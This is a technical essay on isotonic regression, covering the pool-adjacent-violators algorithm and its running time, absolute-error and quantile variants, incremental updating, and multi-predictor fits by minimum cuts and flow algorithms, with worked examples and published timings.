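The statement by Doumèche and colleagues about a nondecreasing $f_\theta$ does not hold for their model as it stands. The loss is a sum over observations, but the model does not meet the other requirements. When it uses waves with frequencies up to m, it has 2m + 1 coefficients. In their French load forecasts m is 10, so the temperature effect has 21 coefficients for eight years of half-hourly data and cannot take a separate value at every observed temperature. The model also has a smoothness penalty.

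The quadratic programme is isotonic regression when the fit has no penalty and each observed predictor value has its own free fitted value. A wave model with at least as many coefficients as distinct predictor values would also qualify if the constraint applied only at those values. Without the penalty, the forecaster would lose the smoothness it provides.

The fit can still be fast when the quadratic programme does not reduce to isotonic regression. Once the computer has built the matrix Φ\*Φ, the programme has one unknown per coefficient, however many observations there are. If the forecaster requires the 21-coefficient curve to be nondecreasing on a grid of 200 temperatures, the programme has 21 unknowns and 199 inequalities, which is small for a standard solver.

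Isotonic regression does run in O(n) time, but the source they cite for this is an odd choice. The abstract of *Isotonic, Convex and Related Splines* (Wright and Wegman, 1980) lists existence and characterisation theorems for monotone and convex splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. It also lists a proof that a spline of the isotonic type converges to the true function as data accumulate. It mentions no algorithm or running time. One of its two special cases is a monotone cubic smoothing spline, which balances closeness to the data against smoothness and so is closer to the penalised model than to isotonic regression.

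Grotzinger and Witzgall are a better source because they present an O(n) algorithm for this problem and verify it with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. They may not have been first, since Busing (2022), in *Monotone Regression*, credits the linear running time to two works, the earlier being Jon Bentley's 1976 doctoral thesis on closest-point problems.

Programs with this running time may be even older. Busing timed a version of the code that Joseph Kruskal wrote for a 1964 method of scaling survey and similarity data. On random data, the code took 0.18 milliseconds for 10,000 observations and 1.9 milliseconds for 100,000, so ten times the data took about eleven times as long.

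### Near neighbours of isotonic regression

**Isotonising a fitted curve.** A forecaster can fit any model without constraints and then apply isotonic regression to its fitted values to remove any decreases. This takes little computation, but the result generally differs from a constrained fit to the data. Averaging each of the five observations with its immediate neighbours gives (3.5, 3.67, 4, 4.33, 4.5). This sequence never falls, so isotonic regression leaves it unchanged, with a squared error of 23.4. Smoothing the isotonic fit in the same way gives (2.5, 3, 4, 5, 5.5), so the order of the two steps matters.

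**Nearly-isotonic regression.** Sometimes the expected direction holds almost everywhere but not quite. A cumulative case count, for instance, drops when an agency removes duplicate records. Ryan Tibshirani and co-authors introduced nearly-isotonic regression in 2011 for sequences of this kind. It replaces the constraint with a penalty on falls:

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\max(f_i - f_{i+1},\, 0)$$

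In the spring model, the stop between two beads now gives way if it has to push with a force greater than λ. For the five points and λ up to 2, the fit is (1, 6 − λ, 4, 2 + λ, 7). At λ = 1 it is (1, 5, 4, 3, 7), where the middle three values still fall, but half as far as in the data. At λ = 2 the middle values meet at 4, and the fit is isotonic for any λ of 2 or more. This threshold is the largest multiplier of the isotonic fit.

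A finite penalty is thus enough to produce the isotonic fit. Chatterjee and Ghoshal (2026), in *Pointwise Minmax Representations for Total Variation Denoising on Graphs*, prove that any λ above n times the range of the data suffices. For the five points this bound is 30, so it can be much larger than necessary. Pastukhov shows that a finite threshold also exists when the objective includes a quadratic smoothness penalty, but above that threshold the fit is the smoothed monotone solution.

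*Piecewise monotone estimation in one-parameter exponential family* (2021) explains that the fit changes linearly with λ between a finite number of breakpoints, and that a modified pooling algorithm computes all the breakpoints in one run. According to *Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* (2019), this algorithm does not extend to general weights or partial orders, for which another method solves the problem one λ at a time, and the forecaster still has to choose λ with either method.

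**Unimodal regression.** If load falls with temperature up to a known point and rises after it, the forecaster can fit a decreasing isotonic regression on the left and an increasing one on the right. If the turning point is unknown, the forecaster can try every split and keep the one with the smallest error. The fit is then no longer guaranteed to be best for other losses, because Jordan and colleagues show that a single unimodal fit is generally not best for all Bregman losses at once.

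Trying every split from scratch is also slow. In Busing's tests, an R program that did this took 0.81 seconds on average for 1,000 observations. A program that instead found the errors for all the splits with one pass from each end of the data took 28 microseconds.

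## The pooling algorithm and its linear running time

M. Ayer, H. D. Brunk and three co-authors published the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm in 1955. It finds the blocks of an isotonic fit in one pass through the sorted data. The algorithm keeps the blocks on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at its top end. It stores each block as three numbers: the weighted sum of its observations, their total weight and their count. The block's mean is the sum divided by the weight.

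1. Put the next observation on top of the stack as a block of its own, with sum $w_i y_i$, weight $w_i$ and count 1.
2. While the stack has at least two blocks and the mean of the top block is no higher than the mean of the block below it, replace the two with one block by adding their sums, weights and counts.
3. If observations remain, return to step 1. Otherwise, go through the stack from the bottom and give each observation the mean of its block.

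For the observations (1, 6, 4, 2, 7), with all weights equal to 1, the stack develops as follows:

| New observation | Merge | Stack afterwards (sum/weight) | Block means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/1 | 1 |
| 6 | none | 1/1, 6/1 | 1, 6 |
| 4 | 6 with 4 | 1/1, 10/2 | 1, 5 |
| 2 | 5 with 2 | 1/1, 12/3 | 1, 4 |
| 7 | none | 1/1, 12/3, 7/1 | 1, 4, 7 |

The last row gives the fit (1, 4, 4, 4, 7).

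The algorithm never has to undo a merge, because two neighbouring blocks that are out of order must share one value in the best fit. Henzi, Mösching and Dümbgen (2020), in *Accelerating the Pool-Adjacent-Violators Algorithm for Isotonic Distributional Regression*, prove this for decreasing fits, and the argument is the same for increasing ones. Suppose the blocks have weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and means $M_1 \ge M_2$, but the best fit gives them different values a < b. Raise a by $t/W_1$ and lower b by $t/W_2$. For small t the values stay in order, and at t = 0 the squared error changes at the rate

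$$2(a - b) - 2(M_1 - M_2) < 0$$

The error falls, so the fit was not the best. When the pass ends, the block means are in increasing order. They minimize the error for these blocks even without the order constraint, so they also minimize it with the constraint.

### Counting the steps

Each observation creates one block and each merge removes one. Gokcesu and Gokcesu (2022) point out in *A Log-Linear Time Sequential Optimal Calibration Algorithm for Quantized Isotonic L2 Regression* that if n observations end up in B blocks, the algorithm has therefore made n − B merges. For the five points, that is 5 − 3 = 2. A single low observation can set off a long chain of merges, but only by using up blocks that earlier observations created, so the total number of merges never exceeds n − 1. Each merge follows one comparison, and each observation adds at most one more comparison, which finds two blocks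 in the right order and ends step 2. The total is below 2n comparisons. Each comparison or merge takes a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so the running time is O(n).

The linear running time assumes that the data are already sorted by the predictor. Sorting n observations takes O(n log n) steps, where log n is roughly the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1, about 13 for n = 10,000. For unsorted data, sorting time therefore grows faster than pooling time. Time series arrive in order, so a fit against time needs no sorting. An analyst who alternates between fitting a season effect and a monotone price effect has to sort by price only once, because the prices don't change between rounds.

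### Programs that take quadratic time

A program that performs the same merges can easily take O(n²) steps, for example by returning to the first observation after every merge. Take 10,000 observations that rise from 1 to 5,000 in the first half, jump to 10,000 and then fall to 5,001. Pooling the second half into one block takes 4,999 merges. A program that restarts each time passes over the 5,000 ordered values of the first half before every merge and makes about 25 million comparisons, while the stack version makes about 15,000.

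An implementation can also write the new mean into every position of the block after each merge. If the data decrease throughout, the merges rewrite 2, then 3, then 4 values and so on up to n, about n²/2 in total. Storing the mean once per block and filling in the fitted values at the end avoids this repeated writing.

Busing translated 15 published programs into C and timed them on a MacBook Pro with a 2.3 GHz Intel Core i9 processor. The test data rose from 1 to n/2 and fell back to 1. Seven of the programs took quadratic time. The average times for four programs, in milliseconds, were:

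| Program | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busing's own | 0.010 | 0.074 | 1.1 |
| Kruskal's, from 1964 | 0.016 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
| isoreg, from the R language | 0.30 | 28 | 2,782 |
| isopava | 1.0 | 109 | 11,004 |

The isopava program restarts its scan and rewrites the fitted values after each merge. At 100,000 observations it took 11 seconds, almost 10,000 times as long as Busing's program. At 1,000 observations it took only a millisecond, so a forecaster who uses it on small data sets might not notice how much it slows down on large ones.

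On random data, the eight linear-time programs took 1.3 to 2.4 milliseconds for 100,000 observations. Busing's was the fastest, partly because after a merge it checks whether the next observations also belong in the block before it looks back at earlier blocks.

scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, had the same fault. Andrew Tulloch reported in a change note, *ENH - Improve performance of isotonic regression*, that its existing code scaled roughly quadratically because it removed single elements from an array inside the main loop, and each removal takes up to n steps. He replaced the code with a linear-time version. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, uses Busing's algorithm.

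### The greatest convex minorant

Pooling also has a geometric form. Let $S_k$ be the sum of the first k observations, with $S_0 = 0$, and plot $S_k$ against k. The average of observations a + 1 to b is then the slope of the straight line from point a to point b. The greatest convex minorant of these points is the highest convex curve that lies on or below all of them. It has the shape of a string that runs underneath the points and is pulled tight between the first and the last. Its slopes are the isotonic fit:

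| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| Greatest convex minorant | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 20 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope since the previous point | | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The gaps at k = 1 to 4 are (0, 2, 2, 0), the same as the multipliers found earlier with beads and springs. They match because the gap at k is the sum of the first k differences between observation and fit, and the force balance makes that sum equal to $\lambda_k$. The gaps are never negative, because the minorant never rises above the points. They are zero wherever the slope changes, because a tight string bends only where it touches a point. The slopes never decrease, because the minorant is convex. Together these facts are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, so the slopes must be the fit.

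Each merge cuts a corner off the path of cumulative sums. When the algorithm pools 6 and 4, it replaces the path through the heights 1, 7 and 11 with a straight line from 1 to 11, which passes through 6. When it then pools the 2 with them, it replaces that line with one from 1 to 13, which passes through 5 and 9. Rote (2019), in *Isotonic Regression by Dynamic Programming*, notes that the standard incremental method for finding the lower boundary of a set of points does the same calculations as pooling. With unequal weights, the horizontal step for observation i has length $w_i$ and the vertical step is $w_i y_i$.

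According to RDocumentation's *isoreg*, the R function returns the fitted values, the cumulative sums and the positions of the minorant's kinks.

### Comparison with a general solver

A general quadratic-programming solver would find the same fit. Many such solvers use an interior-point method, which replaces the inequalities with a penalty that grows without limit as neighbouring values approach each other. The solver gradually weakens the penalty and solves a system of n linear equations at each iteration. It usually needs a few dozen iterations.

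The running time depends on whether the solver treats the matrix of these equations as dense, meaning that any entry may be nonzero. If it does, one iteration takes about n³/3 multiplications. For n = 10,000 that is 333 billion, or more than five minutes at a billion per second, and the matrix alone takes up 800 megabytes. But each inequality $f_i \le f_{i+1}$ involves only two neighbours, so the matrix has nonzero entries only on its diagonal and directly beside it. A solver that uses this structure needs a number of steps proportional to n per iteration.

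Such a solver is slower than pooling by roughly a constant factor, and its answer is accurate only to a chosen tolerance. Fitted values that should be equal differ slightly, so the analyst needs a threshold to identify the blocks. The solver is more flexible, however. For example, it can handle the squared-difference penalty from the smoothed monotone fit, which pooling cannot. That penalty adds entries only on the same three diagonals, so each iteration still takes O(n) steps.

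Pooling is faster because, on a chain, each merge makes one more constraint active and no constraint ever becomes inactive again. The algorithm therefore passes through at most n of the $2^{n-1}$ combinations of active and inactive constraints.

The linear running time does not carry over to general orders, where some pairs of observations are not comparable. *Fast, Provable Algorithms for Isotonic Regression in all ℓp-norms* (2015) gives an optimisation method that works for any order and has a running time of about $m^{1.5}$ times logarithmic factors, where m is the number of inequalities. For a chain of 10,000 observations, $m^{1.5}$ is about a million.

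### Absolute error and quantiles

Pooling also works for absolute error, where each block takes its median, but merging blocks takes more work. The mean of a merged block can be computed from the two blocks' sums and weights, but its median can't be computed from their medians alone. For example, the groups (1, 5, 6) and (4, 5, 9) both have median 5, but adding the observations 2 and 3 to each group gives medians of 3 and 4, respectively. A program therefore has to keep each block's observations in a data structure that it can merge quickly. According to *L infinity Isotonic Regression for Linear, Multidimensional, and Tree Orders* (2015), pooling then takes O(n log n) time, compared with O(n) for squared error.

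Rote reaches the same running time with a simpler program based on dynamic programming, which solves a problem by extending the solutions of smaller ones. Let $F_k(x)$ be the smallest total absolute error for the first k observations if the k-th fitted value is x. Then

$$F_k(x) = |x - y_k| + \min_{z \le x} F_{k-1}(z)$$

because the previous fitted value z can be anything up to x. Each $F_k$ is convex and made of straight pieces, so the program only needs to store the places where its slope changes. It keeps them in a priority queue, a structure from which a program can quickly take the largest element.

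With equal weights, the first part of the program is very short. For each observation, insert its value into the queue twice, remove the largest element once, and record the largest element that remains as $p_k$. The two insertions are there because the slope of $|x - y_k|$ rises by 2, from −1 to 1, at $y_k$. The removal flattens the rising part of the function, since the minimum over all z ≤ x cannot increase with x. The recorded value $p_k$ is where $F_k$ is smallest. For the five points the steps are:

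| Observation | Queue after two insertions | Queue after the removal | $p_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1, 6, 6 | 1, 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 4, 6 | 1, 4, 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 2, 4, 7, 7 | 1, 2, 2, 4, 7 | 7 |

The second part works backwards from the last fitted value, which is $p_n$. Each earlier fitted value is the smaller of $p_k$ and the fitted value to its right. This gives (1, 4, 4, 4, 7), the same as least squares, because the middle block (6, 4, 2) has both mean and median 4. An absolute-error fit need not be unique. For the observations (3, 1), any shared value from 1 to 3 has a total error of 2, and Rote's program returns the lowest such value.

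Each insertion or removal takes O(log n) steps, so the total is O(n log n). Rote explains that squared error avoids the logarithm because new breakpoints appear only at the right-hand end of the function, where a stack can hold them. With absolute error, a new breakpoint can fall anywhere among the old ones. Fernandes (2026) provides the program in R in *Bivariate Isotonic Regression by Dynamic Programming*.

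A small change to the program produces quantile forecasts. A grid operator may want a load level that demand exceeds only one time in ten. The usual loss for this level weights a forecast that is one unit too low nine times as heavily as one that is one unit too high. For each observation, the program inserts ten copies and removes the largest element once, which gives (1, 6, 6, 6, 7) for the five points. Removing the largest element nine times instead gives the fit for the level that demand exceeds nine times in ten, (1, 2, 2, 2, 7).

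### Refitting when new data arrive

If a new observation comes last in the order, as it always does when the predictor is time, the forecaster can keep the stack and run step 2 once more. Suppose a sixth observation is added to the five points. If it is 9, the stack gains one block and no earlier fitted value changes. If it is 0, it merges with the 7 to give 3.5, which is below the middle block's value of 4, so that block merges too. The fit becomes (1, 3.8, 3.8, 3.8, 3.8, 3.8), and a forecast that repeats the last fitted value drops from 7 to 3.8.

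Gokcesu and Gokcesu show that such an update takes constant time on average, although a single update can take up to n steps. A test that refits the model after every new observation and forecasts the next one therefore takes at most a constant factor longer than one fit of the full data. This stops working if the forecaster also drops old observations. For example, when the 5 is dropped from the block (5, 1, 2), the rest should split into 1 and 2, but the block's stored sum and weight are not enough to find that split.

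When the predictor is price or temperature, a new observation usually falls between existing ones. Adding y = 10 at x = 3.5 to the five points splits the middle block into (6, 4), with mean 5, and (10, 2), with mean 6. The fit at x = 1, 2, 3, 3.5, 4, 5 becomes (1, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7). The stack for the old data cannot produce this split either.

The simplest way to add an observation is to insert it into the sorted list and refit, which takes O(n) steps. At Busing's speeds for random data, one refit takes about 0.12 milliseconds for 10,000 observations, so a model updated every hour does not need a faster method. In a test that refits after every observation, the total time grows as n², reaching about 0.6 seconds for 10,000 observations and about a minute for 100,000.

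When one value in the data changes, a program has to redo only part of the fit. Henzi and colleagues show that when a value rises in an increasing fit, all blocks to the left of the affected block stay as they are, and blocks to the right can only merge. Inside the affected block, only the observations before the changed one can separate. If the value falls, the same holds with left and right reversed. The result also covers new observations, because the forecaster can first insert the observation with the fitted value of a neighbouring block, which leaves the fit unchanged, and then move it to its real value.

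Henzi and colleagues tested this shortcut on fits of whole distributions, which require a sequence of isotonic regressions, each differing from the previous one in a single value. With 10,000 pairs of observations, it was about 12 times as fast as pooling from scratch when predictor and response were unrelated, and about 170 times as fast when their correlation was 0.9. A strong relation produces many small blocks, so each change affects few observations. In the worst case, the shortcut still takes O(n) steps.

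Gokcesu and Gokcesu instead use a tree of partial fits, so a new observation changes only about log n of them. An update takes O(K log n) steps, where K is the largest number of blocks in any partial fit. K can be as large as n, but it is at most 101 if the forecaster needs only probabilities in whole percentages. They prove that rounding each block mean to the nearest allowed value gives the best monotone fit that uses only those values.

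## Isotonic regression with several predictors

A forecaster may know that a product's sales rise with both its discount and its advertising budget. Pooling cannot fit both effects at once because it needs the observations in a single order, which two predictors do not provide. If one month had the larger discount and another the larger advertising budget, the forecaster cannot say which should have had higher sales.

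The forecaster does know a partial order. One observation is below another if it is no higher on any predictor and lower on at least one. Two observations are comparable if one of them is below the other. With $x_i$ now standing for all the predictor values of observation i, isotonic regression minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f_i\le f_j \ \text{ whenever } x_i \text{ is below } x_j$$

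A predictor with a negative effect, such as price, enters with its sign reversed. The programme has one inequality per comparable pair and the same optimality conditions as before, so each fitted value is still the mean of its block. A block is now a region instead of an interval.

Suppose the five observations also have a second predictor z:

| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
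| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| z | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| y | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Isotonic fit | 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Observation 2 is lower than observations 3 and 4 on x but higher on z, so it is not comparable with either and keeps its value of 6. Observations 3 and 4 are comparable and their values are out of order, so the fit replaces both values with their mean. The squared error is 2, compared with 8 when x was the only predictor.

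### Counting the inequalities

Eight of the ten pairs in this example are comparable, but the programme needs only five inequalities: $f_1\le f_2\le f_5$ and $f_1\le f_3\le f_4\le f_5$. The other three follow from these. In general, an inequality is redundant if a third observation lies between the two it connects. Pastukhov notes that on a grid only neighbouring cells need an inequality. A 100 by 100 grid has about 25.5 million comparable pairs but needs only 19,800 inequalities.

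For data that do not lie on a grid, the number depends on how many predictors there are. With d independent predictors and no ties, two observations are comparable with probability $2^{1-d}$, because one of them has to be higher on every predictor. For 1,000 observations, which form 499,500 pairs, the average numbers are:

| Predictors | Comparable pairs | Inequalities needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499,500 | 999 |
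| 2 | 249,750 | about 5,500 |
| 5 | about 31,200 | about 15,000 |
| 10 | about 976 | about 960 |

A programme that includes a constraint for every comparable pair of observations is largest, and takes longest to solve, when there are few predictors, because more pairs are then comparable. Dropping the constraints already implied by others saves nearly all of this work with two predictors but almost none with ten.

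With ten predictors the constraint also has little effect. The average observation is comparable with only two others, so the fit can follow the noise in most of the data. Luss, Rosset and Shahar (2011), in *Efficient regularized isotonic regression with application to gene–gene interaction search*, fitted 12,000 simulated observations whose response was a sum of squared predictors plus noise. With two predictors the fit had about 1,000 regions. With eight it had about 10,600, nearly one per observation, and this overfitting reduced its accuracy on new data.

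Forecasts at new points have the same difficulty. The usual rule, given in *Isotonic and Convex Regression*, is to take the largest fitted value among the observations at or below the new point, or the smallest fitted value of all if there are none. In the example, observations 1 and 3 lie below the point x = 3.5, z = 2.5, so its forecast is 3, although any value up to 7 would respect the order. With ten independent predictors and 1,000 observations, at least 37% of new points have no observation below them, so they all get the same forecast.

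Dropping redundant inequalities does not always shorten the list. Suppose that in one group of 500 observations the second predictor falls as the first rises, so that no two are comparable. A second group of 500 follows the same pattern, but each of its observations is higher on both predictors than all of the first group. No observation lies between the groups, so none of the 250,000 inequalities linking them is redundant. Adding one point between the groups, with no data of its own, reduces the number to 1,000, with 500 linking the point to each group.

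The computer scientist Quentin Stout showed that adding points of this kind can turn any n observations with d predictors into a network of $O(n\log^{d-1}n)$ points and $O(n\log^{d-1}n)$ inequalities. Kyng, Rao and Sachdeva (2015) use this result in *Fast, Provable Algorithms for Isotonic Regression in all ℓp-norms*.

### Pooling rows and columns in turn

On a grid, every row is a chain and so is every column. Richard Dykstra and Tim Robertson published a method in 1982 that pools all the rows, then all the columns, and repeats. The method needs one correction to reach the least-squares fit. Take a grid whose values should rise to the right and downward:

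| Observed | | | Pooled without correction | | | Best fit | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | | 1.5 | 3 | | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 9 | | 1.5 | 9 | | 2 | 9 |

Pooling the rows changes the first row to (3, 3), and pooling the columns then changes the first column to (1.5, 1.5). The result is monotone, so further pooling would not change it, but its squared error is 31.5, whereas the minimum is 24. Dykstra and Robertson's method avoids this by undoing the changes from the previous row pass before it pools the rows again, and likewise for the columns. After the second round the three low values are 1.875, 2.25 and 1.875, and each further round cuts their distance from 2, the optimal value, to a quarter.

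A pass takes O(n) steps for n cells, because each cell belongs to one row and one column. However, Luss and colleagues note that the total work has no known polynomial bound, and they consider the method impractical beyond a few thousand observations. The method also needs a grid. If 1,000 observations all have different discounts and advertising budgets, the grid has a million cells, 999,000 of them empty.

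### Splitting by minimum cuts

Luss and colleagues instead start with all observations in one group. Their algorithm gives every member the group mean as its fitted value and subtracts that mean from each response. It then looks for a set of observations whose fitted values it can raise. To preserve the order, this must be an upper set, which includes everything in the group that is above any of its members. The algorithm picks the upper set with the largest sum of differences, separates it from the rest of the group and treats each part in the same way. If no upper set has a positive sum, the group is a block.

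The five observations have mean 4 and differences (−3, 2, 0, −2, 3). The best upper set contains observations 2 and 5, with a sum of 5. The whole run takes three splits:

| Groups | Fitted values |
|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| {1, 3, 4}, {2, 5} | 2.33, 6.5, 2.33, 2.33, 6.5 |
| {1}, {3, 4}, {2, 5} | 1, 6.5, 3, 3, 6.5 |
| {1}, {3, 4}, {2}, {5} | 1, 6, 3, 3, 7 |

The algorithm never has to undo a split. For any level c, the observations with final fitted values above c form an upper set with the largest possible sum of y − c. Splitting a group at its mean therefore separates the observations whose final fitted values exceed that mean from the rest. Observations in the same final block have the same fitted value, so a split never separates them. Luss and colleagues also prove that every intermediate fit is monotone, so a forecaster can stop early and keep a simpler surface.

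There may be an enormous number of upper sets, but finding the best one is a minimum-cut problem on a network of pipes. Water enters the network at a source and leaves at a sink. A pipe runs from the source to each observation above the mean, and from each observation below the mean to the sink. The capacity of each of these pipes is the size of the observation's difference from the mean. For every inequality $f_i\le f_j$, a pipe of unlimited capacity runs from i to j. A cut is a set of pipes whose removal stops all flow from source to sink. The smallest total capacity of any cut equals the largest possible flow, so a maximum-flow algorithm finds both. The observations still connected to the source after the smallest cut form the best upper set.

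In the group {1, 3, 4}, for instance, the differences from the mean are −4/3, 5/3 and −1/3. Water can run from the source through observations 3 and 4 to the sink, but the pipe from observation 4 to the sink holds only 1/3. Cutting this pipe stops the flow and leaves observations 3 and 4 connected to the source. Their differences sum to 5/3 − 1/3 = 4/3, and the algorithm splits them from observation 1.

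Each split needs one maximum-flow computation, which takes O(n³) steps with the older methods that Luss and colleagues cite. There are at most n − 1 splits, so the total is O(n⁴). This worst case requires very lopsided splits. If no part ever contains more than 99% of its group, the total is at most about 50 times n³.

The algorithm can also cut each group at the middle of the range in which its fitted values can still lie, instead of at the group mean. Each round then halves that range, so 20 rounds locate all fitted values to within a millionth of the range of the data. The networks in one round are together no larger than the original network, so the total work is about that of 20 maximum-flow computations. Parametric maximum-flow algorithms find the cuts for all levels in one run. According to *Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals*, Hochbaum and Queyranne developed the connection with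 isotonic regression in 2003.

*Generalized Isotonic Regression* (2011) extends the recursion to convex losses in general, replacing the differences from the mean with derivatives of the loss.

### The fit as a flow

The multipliers of the inequalities form a flow. The observed values are amounts stored at the observations, and any amount can move along an inequality from the observation lower in the order to the higher one, but never back. The isotonic fit is the set of stored amounts with the smallest sum of squares that such moves can reach. For the five observations, the only useful move is one unit from observation 3 to observation 4, which changes (1, 6, 4, 2, 7) into (1, 6, 3, 3, 7) and lowers the sum of squares from 106 to 104.

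Kyng and colleagues solve the original programme with an interior-point method, which solves a system of linear equations in each iteration. They prove that solving these equations to within about 10% is enough, and they construct a fast solver for them. For m inequalities, the method needs about $\sqrt m$ iterations, each taking nearly linear time. The resulting fit is approximate, with a squared error that exceeds the smallest possible by at most a chosen amount δ.

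Chen, Kyng and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*, work on the flow instead. Their algorithm makes about m small improvements, each rerouting flow around a single cycle in the network. A data structure that changes only slightly between improvements finds each cycle with very little computation. They derive the flow form of isotonic regression and prove that the same running time applies to any partial order, again up to a tiny error. Their algorithm is randomised, and *A Deterministic Almost-Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum-Cost Flow* (2023) presents one that uses no random numbers.

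The proved running times for squared error are:

| Method | Observations it can handle | Proved bound on the number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling rows and columns | on a grid | O(n) per pass, no bound on the number of passes |
| General interior-point solver | any | O(max(m, n)³) |
| Recursive splitting with older flow methods | any | O(n⁴) |
| Stout's earlier algorithms | two predictors | O(n² log n) |
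| Stout's earlier algorithms | any | O(n²m + n³ log n) |
| Interior point with approximate solutions | any | O(m^1.5 log³ n) |
| Almost-linear flow | any | m^(1+o(1)) |

The o(1) in the last row shrinks to zero as m grows. With Stout's network, m is n times logarithmic factors, so the last bound is almost linear in n for any fixed number of predictors. But the terms that the notation hides can be large. For a grid of 10,000 cells, $m^{1.5}$ is about 2.8 million, and the logarithmic factors in the bound of Kyng and colleagues multiply this by roughly 2,000 for an error below a millionth.

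### Measured speed

Luss and colleagues report exact fits for tens of thousands of observations in minutes, much faster than O(n⁴) would suggest. Kyng and colleagues timed a Matlab program on grids filled with random noise. It took 11 seconds for 5,000 cells and 156 seconds for 80,000, so 16 times the data took 14 times as long. The program takes longer steps than the algorithm in their proof. The only known bound on the number of iterations is worse for these longer steps, but 110 iterations were enough for 80,000 cells. Both programs are still far slower than pooling on a chain.

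The almost-linear flow algorithm had no implementation until *Partial Implementation of Max Flow and Min Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (2024) implemented parts of it. In *A Practical Combinatorial Interior Point Method for Minimum-Cost Flow*, Schätzle, Meierhans and colleagues (2026) built a full solver on its main ideas and compared it with two solvers from LEMON, an established library of graph algorithms. As the networks grew, their solver's running time increased at about the same rate as LEMON's on five of twelve families of test networks and more slowly on two. On one family it grew as $m^{1.04}$, against $m^{1.48}$ for LEMON. These tests used minimum-cost flow problems, whereas isotonic regression has squared costs, which a solver has to handle differently.

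Methods for isotonic regression with several predictors and arbitrary observations have had polynomial time bounds for decades, and Chen and colleagues brought the bound close to the best possible in 2022. *Isotonic and Convex Regression* was therefore wrong about the theory when it stated in December 2025 that good algorithms are not available for more than one predictor except in special cases. The review mostly cites work on grids. It may have omitted the general methods because few statisticians knew of them. Luss and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the splitting method did not seem to be well known among statisticians. Its first version came from a 1985 paper by Maxwell and Muckstadt on how often factories and warehouses should reorder stock, and Luss and colleagues reinvented it before they found the earlier work.

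The statement is more accurate as a description of what forecasters can easily use. Pooling on a chain is a standard function in R and Python, while the programs by Luss and colleagues and by Kyng and colleagues are research code in Matlab. Specialists do not always cite the newest bound on running time. For example, Carlsson, Mwai and Johansson (2026) use partial-order fits to learn people's preferences in *Latent Order Bandits*, and they quote a running time of about $m^{1.5}$.

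### Why the recursion for a chain fails on a grid

On a chain, Rote's dynamic programme for absolute error only has to keep the smallest error so far as a function of the latest fitted value, because earlier values affect later ones only through it. On a grid, each cell limits both the cell to its right and the cell below it, so the smallest error so far depends on the fitted values along a whole diagonal. For a 100 by 100 grid, that is a function of up to 100 variables.

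Fernandes nevertheless extends Rote's programme to grids. The extended program reads the cells diagonal by diagonal into one queue, as if they formed a chain, and records a value for each. It then works backwards from the last cell and lowers any value that exceeds its neighbour to the right or below. A small grid shows what goes wrong:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
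| Row 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The queue receives the values in the order 0, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, and the program records 0 for the last cell. The backward pass then reduces every cell to 0, which gives a total absolute error of 20. A fit with 0 in row 1 and 10 in row 2 is also monotone and has an error of 10. The zeros in row 1 pulled the last cell down, although they do not conflict with a high value there.

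The same fault probably explains an odd result in Fernandes's application, which fits the average salary of baseball players on a grid of runs and hits. The mean absolute error was 271.9 for the absolute-error fit and 168.8 for the least-squares fit. An exact absolute-error fit cannot have a larger absolute error than the least-squares fit on the same cells and weights, because it has the smallest absolute error of all monotone surfaces. Fernandes instead attributes the gap to the smoother surface of the absolute-error fit. In the small grid above, the least-squares fit also has a smaller total absolute error, 13.3, than the program's fit. Stout's exact algorithm is a better choice for forecasters who want an absolute-error fit with two predictors, and Kyng and colleagues give its running time as O(n log² n).

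The baseball grid also has no players in 17 of its 42 cells, a problem forecasters will often meet. Fernandes fills these cells by carrying forward the last value in the row or column, and the fit then uses the invented salaries as data. Pastukhov describes an alternative from Beran and Dümbgen (2010), which gives empty cells zero weight and adds a small penalty on squared differences between neighbouring cells. The data alone do not determine the fitted values in empty cells, so the penalty is needed to fill them by smooth interpolation.

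### Sums of monotone functions

A much cheaper model adds up separate effects:

$$f(x)=c+g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_d(x_d)$$

Each $g_k$ is a nondecreasing function of one predictor. The forecaster can fit the model by back-fitting, which extends the alternation between season and price effects to d functions. It updates each function in turn by pooling, with the others held fixed, and repeats the cycle until the values settle. Once the data have been sorted by each predictor, a cycle takes O(dn) steps. Guntuboyina and Sen note that the programme has only O(n) inequalities for a fixed number of predictors, so a standard solver can also handle it.

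The constraint does not weaken as predictors are added, because each predictor's function must be monotone along its own ordering of the observations. With ten predictors and 1,000 observations there are 9,990 inequalities, compared with about 960 in the partial order. Forecasting is also easier, because each predictor value of a new point only has to lie within the observed range, and no earlier observation has to be below the point on every predictor.

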